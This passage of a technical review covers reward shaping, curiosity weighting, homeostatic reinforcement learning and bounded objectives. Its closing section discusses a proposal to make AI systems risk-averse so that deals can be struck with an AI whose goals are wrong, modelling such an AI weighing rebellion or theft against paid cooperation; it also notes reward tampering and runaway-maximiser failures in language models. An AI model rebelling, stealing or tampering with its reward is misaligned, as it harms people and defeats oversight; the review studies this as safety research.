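F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

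The sum still telescopes because the potential used when the agent arrives in a state is used again when it leaves. Only −Φ₀(s₀) remains if the potentials stay bounded in an endless task, or if the final potential is fixed in a task that ends.

A declining weight on a shaping reward belongs inside the potential, but a common mistake is to multiply the whole reward by it. Suppose Φ(A) is 0, Φ(B) is 10, there is no discounting, and the weight drops from 1 to 0.5 just as the agent reaches B. If the weight multiplies the whole reward, the agent earns 10 going from A to B and loses 5 going back, for a net gain of 5. With the weight inside the potential, the potential of B is already 5 when the agent arrives, so the agent earns 5 on the way there and loses 5 on the way back.

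Whether the guarantee carries over to the original task also depends on what makes the potential change. It carries over if the potential depends only on the time, or on a summary of experience that evolves like a Markov state, such as a belief. If the potential depends on the agent's network weights, Bahrpeyma argues that the telescoping argument applies only to a much larger problem in which those weights are part of the state, so the best policies of the original task are not guaranteed to stay the same.

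In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn arbitrary advice into a changing potential and claimed that it would not change the best policy. Behboudian and colleagues later showed, by proof and by experiment, that it could. Correcting the method removed much of its benefit in the tasks they tested. Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged and instead applies the advice directly to the choice of actions, reducing the advice's influence to zero over time.

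### Replay buffers, learned values and normalized rewards

Many agents store past moves in a *replay buffer* and learn from random samples of it. When the potential changes, the stored shaping rewards become outdated. Bahrpeyma describes several ways to handle this, one of which recreates the bicycle problem.

Suppose Φ(A) was 2 and Φ(B) was 3 when the agent moved from A to B and back. Without discounting, it earned 1 and then −1. Both potentials have since doubled, to 4 and 6. If the program uses the new potential for the state the agent enters but the old one for the state it leaves, the first move now earns 6 − 2 = 4 and the second earns 4 − 3 = 1, so the loop earns 5 instead of 0.

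Recomputing both potentials avoids this error and gives rewards of 2 and −2, the same as under fixed potentials of 4 and 6, though the agent then faces a slightly different learning problem after every revision. It could instead store both original potentials with each move, which preserves the reward it earned. But a sample from the buffer then mixes rewards from many versions of the potential, so the network has to fit a changing target. Bahrpeyma suggests keeping the potential fixed for a period of training and emptying the buffer before each change, which discards experience. The review found no controlled study of which approach works best.

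In a 2026 preprint, Müller and Kudenko train a potential on the preferences of a vision-language model, a network that can compare images with a written goal. They periodically retrain the potential and recompute the rewards in the buffer. They claim that the guarantee for changing potentials applies to their method. Bahrpeyma does not count this as confirmed, because their description does not specify how they recompute the rewards, and even consistent recomputation would not be enough to prove the claim.

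In 2025, Adamczyk and colleagues used the agent's current value estimates as the potential and reported faster training across a suite of Atari games. The method needs no knowledge from the designer, but it creates a feedback loop, since the estimates determine the rewards from which the agent learns its next estimates. Proofs of convergence exist for agents that store values in tables, but they do not cover neural networks that learn from a replay buffer. Bahrpeyma proposes computing the potential from a slowly updated copy of the network as a precaution, though this is not a proven solution. The designer also has to set the learned potential to zero in final states, because training won't necessarily do so.

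Reward normalization can upset the balance between task and shaping rewards. Many programs divide rewards by a running estimate of their spread. When this estimate changes between two moves, the agent gains shaping rewards at one scale and loses them at another, as with the declining weight above. Bahrpeyma recommends tracking the two kinds of reward separately. Clipping, which DQN used on its Atari rewards, would be worse. In the bicycle example, the agent gains 9.9 points in small steps and loses them in a single large one, so a limit of −1 per step would let it keep most of them.

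In an endless task, adding the same constant to every potential does not change the ranking of policies. But Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that such shifts measurably affected learning with neural networks.

### Learning how much to trust an extra reward

Potential-based shaping keeps the goal unchanged by restricting the form of the extra reward. Another approach is to accept an extra reward of any form and learn how much weight to give it in each state.

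Hu and colleagues developed this idea in 2020. They assumed a designer has supplied a shaping reward f that may help in some states and hurt in others. The agent trains on r + zf, where r is the task reward and z is a learned weight that can differ between states. The lower level of training improves the agent's policy on the combined reward, while the upper level adjusts z to increase the return from r alone.

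The upper level is difficult because z affects the task return only through what the agent learns to do. The algorithm therefore has to estimate how a small change in z would change the policy, and how that would affect the task return. Suppose f gives the agent 0.5 for entering a dead end. A higher weight there would make the agent enter more often and lower its task return, so the algorithm reduces the weight. If the weight can go below zero, the bonus can become a useful penalty for entering.

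Hu and colleagues derived three algorithms that estimate this effect under different assumptions. Bahrpeyma reports that the algorithms exploited helpful shaping rewards, ignored harmful ones and turned some unhelpful ones into useful ones. The method requires a second optimization on top of the first, and it gives up the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Checking against the task return only makes a harmful weight less likely to survive. In Bahrpeyma's review, none of the shaping methods that adjust themselves to measured performance has an exact guarantee. Such a method could have one in principle, because putting a learned weight inside the potential gives z(s)Φ(s), which is another potential.

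### A weight on curiosity

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, learn a similar weight without the second level of optimization. Their method, ACWI, applies it to an intrinsic reward for curiosity. One network predicts the features of the next state, and the agent earns more when the prediction is wrong. Such rewards encourage exploration and shrink as states become familiar. Most methods multiply them by a fixed number, although exploring from one state may lead towards the goal and exploring from another may lead nowhere. ACWI's combined reward is

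r + αβ(s)I

where I is the curiosity reward, α is fixed at 0.001, and β(s) is a weight between 0.1 and 2 that a small network computes from the state. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The agent collects a batch of moves with its current policy.
2. The curiosity module trains on the batch and measures how surprising each move was. The program standardizes these numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so only moves with above-average surprise earn anything.
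3. The program calculates the discounted task return that followed each move. It then updates the weight network once, to increase the correlation between β(s)I and that return. A small penalty pulls β(s) towards 1.
4. The program computes the combined rewards with the new weights.
5. The agent updates its policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy can change at once.

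Suppose two moves are equally surprising. One starts beside a key and is followed by a task return of 0.9. The other starts in a dead end and is followed by a return of 0. If both weights are 1, the weighted curiosity rewards are equal, so they don't correlate with the returns. Weights of 1.5 for the first move and 0.5 for the second would make the correlation perfect, so the update moves the weights in that direction.

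However, the correlation doesn't show that curiosity caused the success. A state has a high task return if the agent already does well from there, so the objective favours exploration around routes that have worked before. It can also lower the weight in a region that looks worthless only because the agent hasn't yet found the reward there.

Nguyen and Nguyen tested ACWI on five tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings and gets a reward only for success. They compared it with PPO alone and with five fixed curiosity weights from 0.1 to 2, using five runs per method. In the four tasks with doors, keys or boxes, ACWI's learning curves rose faster early on and varied less between runs. Some fixed weights were competitive, but which ones depended on the task.

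In two of these tasks, DoorKey and RedBlueDoors, the weights at first differed across regions of the state space. By the end of training, they had dropped to near the minimum of 0.1 almost everywhere. Part of the benefit may therefore come from reducing curiosity over time rather than from adjusting it to the state. A baseline with a single declining weight would have separated the two effects, but all the baselines used constant weights.

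The fifth task, Empty-16x16, is a large empty room with a goal square. The agent learned the task, but ACWI had no clear advantage, and its weight stayed close to the starting value. Until the agent reaches the goal, nearly every task return is zero, so the curiosity reward has nothing to correlate with. The penalty then keeps β(s) near 1, and the method behaves like one with a fixed weight. The weight therefore cannot help the agent find its first reward, when it most needs guidance on where to explore.

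ACWI also lacks the shaping guarantee, because its extra reward is not a difference of potentials. Nguyen and Nguyen leave theoretical guarantees to future work. With α so small, the curiosity reward may rarely outweigh the task reward, but the method does not prevent it from doing so.

### Curiosity rewards that the agent pays back

Curiosity rewards can keep the guarantee that the best policies of the original task stay the best, provided the rewards are later subtracted. Bahrpeyma describes a 2024 preprint by Forbes and colleagues in which the program subtracts every intrinsic reward in full by the end of the episode. Because of discounting, a later subtraction must be larger than the reward it cancels. If the agent earns a bonus of 1 at step three and γ is 0.9, a subtraction at step five must be 1/0.9², or about 1.23. The rule for when to subtract must not depend on later events.

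Long episodes are a problem for corrections of this kind. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are far apart, earlier corrections did no better than exploration without shaping. In 2025, Forbes and colleagues proposed another method, which kept the benefit of curiosity in this game. It estimates the values of task and intrinsic rewards separately and adjusts the extra reward whenever it would make a worse action look better than the best one. Its guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy, and in practice the correction depends on how accurate the value estimates are.

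### A discount factor that depends on the state

The discount factor can also vary with the state, which changes the weight of all later rewards. In *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a small network chooses a discount between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state. The network is trained to make r + γ(s)V(s′) match a return over several steps, calculated with a separate reference discount that it can't directly change. Training it to reduce the squared temporal difference error fails because the network can lower that error by choosing a small discount everywhere, so that uncertain estimates of the future count for less. In a robot navigation task, training on the squared error gave nearly the same discount in every state, with a mean of 0.911 and a standard deviation of 0.0014. With AdaGamma's objective, the mean was 0.971 and the standard deviation 0.022, although the average return rose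 only from about 26.4 to 27.2. In a simulated humanoid task using SAC (soft actor-critic), a common algorithm for robot control, AdaGamma raised the return from 5,371 with a fixed discount of 0.99 to 6,908. A fixed discount equal to the learned average did worse than AdaGamma, so the variation between states seems to matter. Wang and colleagues prove that learning converges in small tabular problems if the discount for each state is frozen, but it converges to the best policy for the new discounts. Unlike potential-based shaping, the method doesn't guarantee that this policy is also the best one under the original discount.

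## Agents whose rewards depend on their needs

A potential can also depend on the state of the agent's own body, such as how hungry it is. If the reward is the drop in hunger, the same meal gives a starving agent a large reward and a nearly full one a very small reward. The idea comes from psychology, and almost seventy years passed before anyone turned it into a reward function supported by a proof.

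### From Hull's drives to weighted needs

In 1943, the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals act to reduce their *drives*. A drive grows as some bodily quantity, such as water or temperature, moves away from its ideal level, called the *set point*. In this theory, food rewards a hungry rat because it makes the rat less hungry.

Hull's theory dominated the study of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but critics found behaviour it could not explain. Animals eat and drink before they have any deficit. Money, or a light that signals food, can become rewarding although neither reduces a drive. Food delivered directly into the blood, or in some experiments the stomach, relieves hunger but is barely rewarding. Rats quickly learn to run down an alley to drink milk, but not to get milk through a stomach tube. The theory also did not explain how an animal learns which actions will meet a need.

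Reinforcement learning explains how an agent finds rewarding actions, but it takes the reward as given. *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System* (Konidaris and Barto, 2006) combines reinforcement learning with a robot design that represents the robot's goals as a set of drives. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) describes that robot's reward as a weighted sum. Each need has a level from 0 (wholly unmet) to 1 (fully met), and the weights are priorities that change over time, with more weight on resources that are hard to reach. The design therefore needs a separate mechanism to set the priorities.

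### Paying for the drop in drive

Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), made the drive a single number D, which is zero at the set point and grows with the distance from it. The reward for each step is the drop in drive:

r = D(t) − D(t+1)

This approach goes by the name of homeostatic reinforcement learning, after homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its internal conditions stable. Suppose D is the square of the agent's food deficit, and a meal lowers the deficit by 2:

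| Deficit before the meal | Deficit after | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 25 − 9 = 16 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 − 4 = −4 |

This is a state-dependent reward, like the hungry robot's in the first section, but the drive determines how much food is worth at each level of hunger, so the designer no longer has to decide.

The agent also loses reward when it gets hungrier. If its deficit grows from 3 to 5, it loses 16 points, so it gains nothing by starving itself to make the next meal more rewarding. An agent that could write to its own hunger gauge would do best to set it to "full". A later section covers this kind of tampering.

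### Why more reward means less need

The discounted rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

D₁ appears twice, as −D₁ and as γD₁, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. D₂ leaves −γ(1 − γ)D₂, and so on. If the task never ends and the drive is bounded, the return is therefore

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, its initial drive, so the policy with the highest return is the one with the lowest discounted sum of drives. An agent that maximizes this reward therefore also keeps itself as close to its set point as it can. Keramati and Gutkin prove the same for episodes that end at the set point. The return can never exceed D₀, which matters for the bounded objectives in the next section.

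The result depends on discounting. If γ is 1, the second term disappears, and only the first and last drives count. Suppose an agent has a deficit of 2 and has to eat a meal that lowers it by 2 and do a chore that raises it by 2. With γ = 0.9, eating first earns 4 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.4. Doing the chore first earns −12 + 0.9 × 12 = −1.2, because the deficit rises to 4 before the meal. Without discounting, both orders earn 0.

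Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, predict that animals will take the meal first. They also offer this result as a reason why animals discount the future. But discounting is needed here because the reward is based on changes in drive. If the agent instead received a penalty equal to its drive after every step, the total penalty without discounting would be 4 for taking the meal first and 20 for doing the chore first.

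### The part that is not shaping

With the potential Φ = −D, the shaping reward from the previous section is D(t) − γD(t+1). The homeostatic reward is almost the same:

D(t) − D(t+1) = [D(t) − γD(t+1)] − (1 − γ)D(t+1)

The part in square brackets never changes the best policy. The rest is a small penalty for being in need, equal to 0.25 per step when γ = 0.99 and the deficit is 5. A hungry agent that does nothing while its deficit stays at 5 gains 0.25 per step from shaping and loses 0.25 to the penalty, so its reward is 0. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) also note the connection with shaping in their review of the field, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*.

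The size of the running cost doesn't matter if the agent has no other reward, because the cost is then its whole objective. It does matter when a designer adds the homeostatic reward to a task reward. Suppose an agent with a deficit of 5 can either work forever for 0.2 points per step and stay hungry, or eat its fill in one step and then rest without getting hungry again. With γ = 0.99, working is worth 0.2/0.01 = 20 and eating is worth 25, so the agent eats. With γ = 0.999, working is worth 200 and eating is still worth 25, so the agent works and stays hungry. Raising γ to make the agent plan further ahead therefore also makes its needs count for less relative to the task reward.

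A direct penalty of λD per step avoids this because its weight does not depend on γ. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes adding such a penalty to the task objective and suggests that, unlike simple reward shaping, it may prevent task success from compensating for severe internal instability. A weighted sum alone does not ensure this. With λ = 0.01, a deficit of 5 gives a penalty of 0.25 per step, which a task reward of 0.3 outweighs. To give the need priority, a designer would have to constrain the drive itself, for example with a Lagrange multiplier.

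As with shaping, episodes that end need care. The drive at the end affects the return as much as if the agent had stayed at that drive forever. This works well when the agent dies of its deficit. The food-seeking agent in Yoshida (2025) has its set point at 0 and a squared drive, and it dies when its energy level leaves the range from −1 to 1. If no reward follows death, starving is as bad as living at the edge of that range indefinitely. But an agent that fell off a cliff while full would get a slightly higher return than if it had survived, because it would never be hungry again. Hazards unrelated to the deficit therefore need a separate penalty.

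### Several needs at once

For an agent with several needs, Keramati and Gutkin add up the deficits as follows:

D = (|deficit 1|ⁿ + |deficit 2|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m determine how the needs interact. In the table below, the agent's food deficit is 5, and a portion of food or water lowers the matching deficit by 2.

| Drive | Food, no thirst | Food, water deficit 10 | Water, water deficit 10 |
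|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares (n = 2, m = 1) | 16 | 16 | 36 |
| n = 4, m = 2 | 16 | 2.7 | 34.4 |
| Straight-line distance (n = m = 2) | 2 | 0.74 | 1.75 |

With all three drive functions, the very thirsty agent gets more reward for water than for food, although nobody gave water a higher priority. The sum of squares treats the needs separately, so thirst does not affect the reward for food. With n = 4 and m = 2, however, thirst cuts the reward for food from 16 to 2.7. Keramati and Gutkin favour exponents with n > m > 1 because real needs suppress each other. Thirst weakens animals' responses for food, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

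Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, see it as an advantage over Konidaris and Barto's design that their own has no set priorities, since animals work out for themselves what is urgent. The designer still has influence, however, because someone has to decide whether a deficit of one unit means a gram of salt or a litre of water, and that choice determines which deficit is larger.

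The same exponents make the agent averse to risk. If reward is the drop in a single squared deficit, and the deficit starts at 4, a certain meal of 2 units gives a reward of 16 − 4 = 12, while an even chance of 4 units or nothing gives 8 on average. In a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, an agent chose between two compartments that supplied the same average energy, just enough to cover what it used. It learned to prefer the compartment with the steadier supply.

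Every added need also enlarges the state, and Keramati and Gutkin warned in 2011 that learning a value for every combination of internal and external states soon becomes impractical. For habits, they considered a shortcut that multiplies all the learned values by the ratio of the new drive to the old one whenever the internal state changes. If the drive rises from 9 to 36, every value becomes four times as large. The shortcut is exact only if all deficits have grown in the same proportion. Scaling all values equally doesn't change which action is best, so a newly hungry agent would pursue water more vigorously as well as food. Some psychologists report this pattern in animals' habits.

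### Tests against animal behaviour

Keramati and Gutkin simulated an experiment on anticipation because it was the main problem for Hull's theory. Ethanol lowers a rat's body temperature. When a distinctive cue preceded each daily injection, the drop was large on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue but no ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

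In the simulation, an agent saw the cue and chose between warming up and doing nothing. It received ethanol an hour later. Warming up kept its temperature closer to the set point over the next day, so the agent learned to do it. When the ethanol stopped, the response pushed its temperature above the set point, as in the rats. A rival theory, in which the current need multiplies a previously learned value, does not easily explain this result because the rat's temperature is still normal when the cue appears.

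The agent could only warm up fully or not at all, so the smooth improvement in the simulated temperatures comes from averaging over 500 agents that chose the response more and more often. *Gradual proactive regulation of body state by reinforcement learning of homeostasis* (2025) similarly objects that earlier models have no mechanism for gradual anticipatory adjustment from trial to trial.

Keramati and Gutkin assume that the brain estimates from taste how much a food will reduce the drive, and uses this estimate as the reward before the food is digested. They make this assumption to explain why food delivered by tube is a poor reward. A food's actual effect on the body comes later and determines when the animal is full.

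They tested this on an experiment from 1969, in which thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. When the green key stopped working, a new yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and directly to the stomach in the other. The first group began pecking the yellow key, then gradually stopped as their thirst went away. The second group never began pecking it. The simulated agents behaved the same way. Learning accounts for the rise in pecking, and the falling drive accounts for the decline. A learning model alone explains only the rise, and a feedback model alone explains only the decline.

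The result for the second group follows directly from the simulation's assumption that untasted water has an estimated benefit of zero. Real animals may be more flexible. Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better. The theory can account for this if animals update their estimates from experience, but then water delivered by tube should sometimes be rewarding.

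Another simulation tested whether an agent can learn to avoid deadly states without visiting them. The set point was 0, the agent started at 30, and each action moved it one unit up or down. At first it wandered at random, but each step away from the set point reduced its reward and made the agent less likely to repeat it. In a million steps, one agent never went beyond 40. Among 100,000 agents that took 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was 61. A fatal limit at 50 would have killed at least one of these agents, which had no information about where such a limit might lie.

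These simulations reproduce known results, but Keramati and Gutkin also made testable predictions. If a lever delivers 1 gram of food per press for an hour and then only 0.125 grams, their model predicts a short burst of presses, followed by a lower steady rate. Older feedback models predict an immediate switch to a higher steady rate.

### Bodies that change continuously

Laurencon and colleagues objected in 2021 that, in the original theory, an agent's internal state stays the same while it does nothing, so an agent that reaches its set point can stop acting for good. Real bodies keep using up food and water. They therefore moved the theory to continuous time, where the reward is the rate at which the drive falls. The identity becomes

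V = D + ln(γ)J

where J is the discounted total of future drive. Since ln(γ) is negative, the agent still gets the highest value by keeping J as low as possible. With γ = 0.99, ln(γ) is −0.01005, compared with −0.01 in the version with steps.

Their agent is given its drive function but has to learn how its actions change its body and position. One neural network learns this, and another estimates J. The agent occasionally moves at random, but otherwise picks the action that best combines low drive in the next moment with falling J.

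The agent lives in an enclosed two-dimensional area with four resources in fixed but initially unknown places. It can walk, run, turn, eat and sleep. As its muscles tire, it becomes unable to run and then unable to walk, and if it goes too long without sleep, it can only sleep. After training, Laurencon and colleagues mapped the estimated J across the area for an agent that lacked just one resource. The estimate was lowest near the missing resource, so the agent had learned where to go for each need. They did not report how long the agent survived or how their method compared with others.

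The 2024 study used two resources, with set points of 1 and 2, and an agent that started with very little of either. During early exploration, the agent's levels fell below zero, which no animal would survive. The first resource came close to its set point in a run of 6,000 iterations, and the second was approaching its set point in a run of 8,000. By 14,000 iterations, the agent's behaviour had settled and it walked directly between the two resources. Both studies left out chance events and other agents, and kept food in fixed locations.

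Other researchers have used deep reinforcement learning, which relies on large neural networks. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (2021) trained simulated bodies with continuous movement and compared several homeostatic rewards. According to Laurencon and colleagues, the paper found that a simple reward for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour. This makes sense because such a reward is as large for the tenth meal as for the first.

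The review by Yoshida and colleagues lists further versions that learn from camera images or control physical robots. In one study it cites, each need had its own sub-agent, and the sub-agents competed over the next action, which made learning more efficient in complex environments. The review also describes a difficulty that a single task reward does not create, which is that an agent that has found water must stay close enough to drink but also explore for food. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) found that when resources were sparse, agents stocked up on one before leaving to look for another.

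### Where the set points come from

Designers who use homeostatic rewards pick a set point by hand instead of a reward, which may seem no less arbitrary. Keramati and Gutkin argue that in animals, evolution chose the set points. They treat the drive as a measure of how unlikely it is to find a member of the species in a given internal state. A body temperature of 45°C has a high drive because animals that reached it did not survive to have offspring. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* likewise holds that set points are fundamental to an agent's viability rather than arbitrary.

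Some biologists doubt that bodies have set points. They think a stable weight is just the point where opposing processes balance, as the water level in a leaking tank settles where inflow equals outflow. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, because an energy function can describe such a system, with its lowest point at the balance. They also suggest letting the set point shift with experience, which could help explain drug tolerance and obesity.

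The designer of an artificial agent usually has to choose its set point. An engineer can measure the safe range of a robot's battery, but few tasks come with such a range. The choice can have large effects. In *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control*, moving the set point in an unchanged environment caused sudden switches from one kind of behaviour to another.

### Why animals eat when they are full

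Planning partly explains why animals often keep eating when full, even if doing so loses them reward. Suppose an agent is full, its deficit will grow by 1 per step, and it will have no access to food for the next four steps. If it doesn't eat now, its drives over those steps will be 1, 4, 9 and 16, a total of 30. If it eats 2 units too many, its drive will start at 4, followed by 1, 0, 1 and 4, a total of 10. With γ close to 1, the extra meal is the better choice, despite its immediate reward of −4.

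Planning does not explain binge eating, or a taste for saccharin, which has no calories. Keramati and Gutkin attribute the appeal of saccharin to the estimate from taste, which wrongly predicts a drop in hunger. For very palatable food, they add a bonus T that does not depend on need:

r = D(t) − D(t+1) + T

With the squared drive, adding a bonus T to the reward for a meal of size K has the same effect on that reward as raising the set point by T/(2K). For a bonus of 8 and a meal of 2 units, the shift is 2 units. A full agent gets a reward of −4 + 8 = 4 for the meal, the same as an agent with a deficit of 2 gets for ordinary food. In their simulation, agents with ordinary food settled at the set point, while agents with palatable food settled above it and ate more in total.

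The bonus fits evidence that palatable food stimulates the brain's reward system even when an animal does not need energy. But it weakens the theory, because a large enough T can account for almost any amount of overeating, and the agent no longer minimizes its distance from the original set point. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their proof fails when the estimated benefit of food is biased. They also leave out rewards with no known regulatory system, such as novelty and social contact, though later researchers have extended the theory to agents that share each other's needs.

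A designer can introduce the same bias by accident. If a game awards 8 points for every meal and the designer adds them to the homeostatic reward, the points act exactly like T, and the agent learns to overeat.

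## Bounded and diminishing rewards as a limit on maximising

An agent rewarded for reducing a drive can never earn more than the drive it started with, whereas an agent rewarded for every coin has no such limit and so always has a reason to look for another. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) argues that most AI benchmarks reward this unlimited collecting and that this is a safety problem.

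Pihlakas treats two kinds of objective differently. Needs such as food have a target range, and the agent loses points both below and above it. Having too much food therefore counts as failing the food objective itself, in addition to any side effects. He expects such objectives to lower the stakes and so reduce the incentive for extreme actions. Objectives with no natural upper limit, such as money, should have diminishing returns, so that the agent gains more by working on objectives it has neglected. He also wants penalties for unsafe behaviour to grow steeply with the size of the violation, because the reward from an unlimited supply of coins could otherwise outweigh them.

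### Three ways to combine two objectives

Suppose an agent can collect gold and silver, and a designer compares three outcomes under three rules. The first rule adds the amounts. The second adds their square roots, a simple concave function, so each extra unit counts for less than the one before. The third uses only the smaller amount, so the score rises only when the worst-off objective improves. Bold marks the highest-scoring outcome under each rule.

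| Outcome | Gold | Silver | Sum | Sum of square roots | Smaller amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 0 | **81** | 9 | 0 |
| B | 49 | 16 | 65 | **11** | 16 |
| C | 25 | 25 | 50 | 10 | **25** |

The plain sum suits goods that can replace each other. The worst-off rule suits goods that are only useful together, such as left and right shoes, an example Pihlakas borrows from economics. With 81 left shoes and no right ones, nobody has a pair. Most pairs of objectives lie between these two cases, and the concave sum suits them.

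The concave sum still allows neglect. An outcome with 400 gold and no silver scores 20, more than any of the three above. To prevent this, the sum would need a function that levels off or a steep penalty for having no silver. The worst-off rule prevents it too, but is harder to learn from, because an agent with 25 of each gets nothing for another piece of gold until it also finds silver.

Diminishing returns also have to apply to the running total. If the agent takes the square root of each step's reward and finds one coin per step, it gets √1 = 1 every time, so the hundredth coin is worth as much as the first. The designer can instead set the reward for each coin to √(n + 1) − √n, where n is the number of coins the agent already has. The first coin then gives a reward of 1, the second 0.41 and the hundredth 0.05. This reward is state-dependent, so the agent needs access to its coin count.

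### The gridworld benchmarks

Pihlakas built nine small environments to test whether agents can learn such objectives. The agents move around a five-by-five grid and can sense their own food and water levels. In Food Homeostasis, the agent gets points for eating but loses points whenever its food level is too low or too high. Other environments add water, coins, hazards, food that regrows more slowly when little is left, or a second agent that needs the same food.

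He trained three standard algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C (advantage actor-critic), each with three network designs. Every agent trained for about a million steps and then played 100 test episodes of 400 steps, and he repeated the whole procedure 100 times. For comparison, he ran an agent that acted at random, one that followed hand-written rules, and GPT-4o-mini, a small language model OpenAI released in 2024. The table shows average scores when the layout changed between episodes.

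| Environment | What the agent has to do | Random | Best of the nine trained agents | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food Unbounded | Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Danger Tiles | Eat and avoid fixed hazards | −1.15 | 19.81 | 19.85 | 19.89 |
| Predators | Eat and avoid moving hazards | −3.81 | 19.16 | −67.25 | 18.19 |
| Food Homeostasis | Eat enough but not too much | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
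| Food Sustainability | Leave enough food to regrow | 9.04 | 4.67 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| Food-Drink Homeostasis | Balance food and water | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| The same with gold | Also collect gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −169.05 | 16.73 |
| The same with gold and silver | Also collect both | −176.47 | −173.47 | −167.60 | 16.82 |
| Food Sharing | Take turns with another agent | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

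DQN learned to eat almost perfectly when eating more was always better. When it also had to stop eating, it did no better than random actions, although a good score was possible under the rules. Keeping the layout the same in training and testing helped only a little, with the best DQN agent scoring −72.91 in Food Homeostasis.

These results are weaker evidence of runaway maximising than they may seem. The scores are totals, so they do not show whether an agent overate or starved. A score close to that of random actions also suggests that the agent learned very little. Other researchers have had more success training deep networks on homeostatic rewards (see the previous section), so the poor scores may be due to these algorithms, the length of training or the way the score combines its parts. For instance, the points for eating may encourage overeating, as the bonus for palatable food did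 in Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals.

In Food Sustainability, the random agent did best because it took a while to find the food, which gave the food time to spread across the map. The hand-written rules did not account for regrowth. Averages can also hide rare failures. Pihlakas saw cases in which DQN did well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%.

### Language models on long-running tasks

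At each step, GPT-4o-mini received a text description of its surroundings and its internal levels and replied with one word naming its next action. Without any retraining, it played one episode with its rewards shown and then one test episode with them hidden. It had access to earlier messages as far back as its memory allowed.

GPT-4o-mini scored about 16 points more in Food-Drink Homeostasis when gold was available, but its total was still far below zero. An agent that collected gold and ignored its needs would produce this pattern, but other behaviours could too. The result comes from one trial per environment with an old, small model, so it is at most a reason to investigate further. GPT-4o-mini was also the only agent besides the rule-based ones to score above zero in Food Sharing with changing layouts.

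In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked whether the old worry about runaway maximisers applies to language models. People often assume it does not, because these models predict text and were not built to pursue a goal over time. The *BioBlue* tasks are long but simple, and require a model to keep one or more quantities near a target or to balance unbounded objectives. The observations are also simplified, so failures are less likely to come from navigation errors.

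The models showed failures that resembled runaway maximising. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, describe these failures as systematic and say that a general loss of coherence does not explain them. The failures are evidence about how the models act when given a bounded goal in words, but they do not show what would happen if developers trained the models on a bounded reward.

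### Agents that prefer a small sure gain

A different proposal puts the ceiling on how much an agent values money and other resources. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill suggest training AI systems towards the utility function

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

where w is the agent's wealth in dollars, including expected future payments, and α sets how quickly extra money loses its appeal. Utility starts at 0 and approaches 1, however rich the agent becomes. With α = 0.01, a sure $40 is worth 0.33 and an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth 0.32, so the agent takes the sure money. If the sure amount is only $5, worth 0.05, it takes the gamble.

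The ceiling makes an agent with this utility function more cautious than one with square-root utility. The square-root agent would give up a sure $100 for a 1% chance of anything above $1 million. Under the bounded function with α = 0.01, the sure $100 has a utility of 0.63, and a 1% chance of any prize has an expected utility of at most 0.01.

Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, because the agent's wealth doesn't affect its choices between gambles. Starting with w₀ dollars multiplies every exp(−αw) by the same positive factor, exp(−αw₀), which doesn't change how the agent ranks its choices. A trainer can therefore tell which choice is correct without knowing how rich the agent thinks it is, and the agent doesn't take larger risks as its savings grow.

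The purpose is to make deals possible with an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion would succeed with probability q and leave it with nothing if it failed. If it cooperates, it expects humans to pay it x dollars with probability p, and otherwise nothing. Rebellion is worth at most q, so the AI cooperates if

p(1 − exp(−αx)) > q, or x > (1/α) ln(p/(p − q))

With q = 50%, p = 51% and α = 0.01, the payment has to be about $394. If the AI is 90% sure of getting paid, $81 is enough. An AI that valued every dollar equally would have to be paid more than half the universe.

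A larger α isn't always safer. Forethought considers an AI that can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With α = 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing 0.09. With α = 1, $10 is worth almost as much as any larger sum, so stealing has an expected utility of 0.99 and cooperating 0.51.

### Payments that follow the reward

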